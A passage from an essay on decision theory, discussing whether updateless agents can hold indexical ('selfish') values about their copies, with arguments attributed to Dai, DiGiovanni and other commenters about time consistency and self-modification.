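*How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) criticises people who start from a verdict, "I should choose this action", and use it to justify claims about how to make decisions. Dai's argument that A must care equally about both copies depends on such a verdict, that A should push. He supported it by appealing to time consistency, the requirement DiGiovanni rejects.

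### Values about "me" in updateless agents

In 2023 Dai listed this problem first among the difficulties for updateless decision theory. The theory requires a utility function over whole histories of the world, which can't refer to "me", so it avoids the inconsistency by assuming that agents don't have indexical values. But humans seem to have them, and Dai asked what we should do about that. In a discussion of a related theory, he added that an updateless agent can care more about one copy than another, as long as it decides this in advance and doesn't change it because of what it observes. He thought that going back to a theory that updates would also be unsatisfactory, because anyone who could modify themselves would have an incentive to stop using it.

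One researcher replied that committing to care about your copies is always sensible, so failing to do so is irrational. She compared this failure to the impatience that makes people prefer $100 now to $200 next week, and thought rational agents could resolve both through a kind of internal negotiation. Dai still considered most of the problems on his list wide open. The reply is good advice for the original, but if the original never made the commitment, A has already lost its selfish reason to negotiate.

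Another reader pointed out that values that don't refer to "me" are also inconsistent over time if you update on what you learn. For example, the donor refuses Omega even though the money is for a hospital. Removing selfishness therefore wouldn't prevent every reversal.

An original might also choose to leave its copies selfish. In another discussion with Dai, a contributor suggested that a selfish agent might want its future selves to be free to follow their selfish preferences, or might not think modifying itself was worth the effort. Someone else asked how an agent could coherently want A to care only about A and B to care only about B, since it would have to care more about how its copies make decisions than about what happens to them. In the button case, the copies would together suffer two more hours of torture if they were left selfish.

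In his 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai argued that the incentive to self-modify will eventually make almost every agent updateless, if most agents that can remove their indexical values do so and their successors inherit the change. He found it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if hardly anyone did it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents wouldn't update because their predecessors had bound them not to, whereas nobody had bound him. That seems a fair answer, since the spread of a practice shows only that it suited the agents who adopted it. By the same reasoning, an A whose original took no precautions can't settle what to do by asking what most other copies would do.
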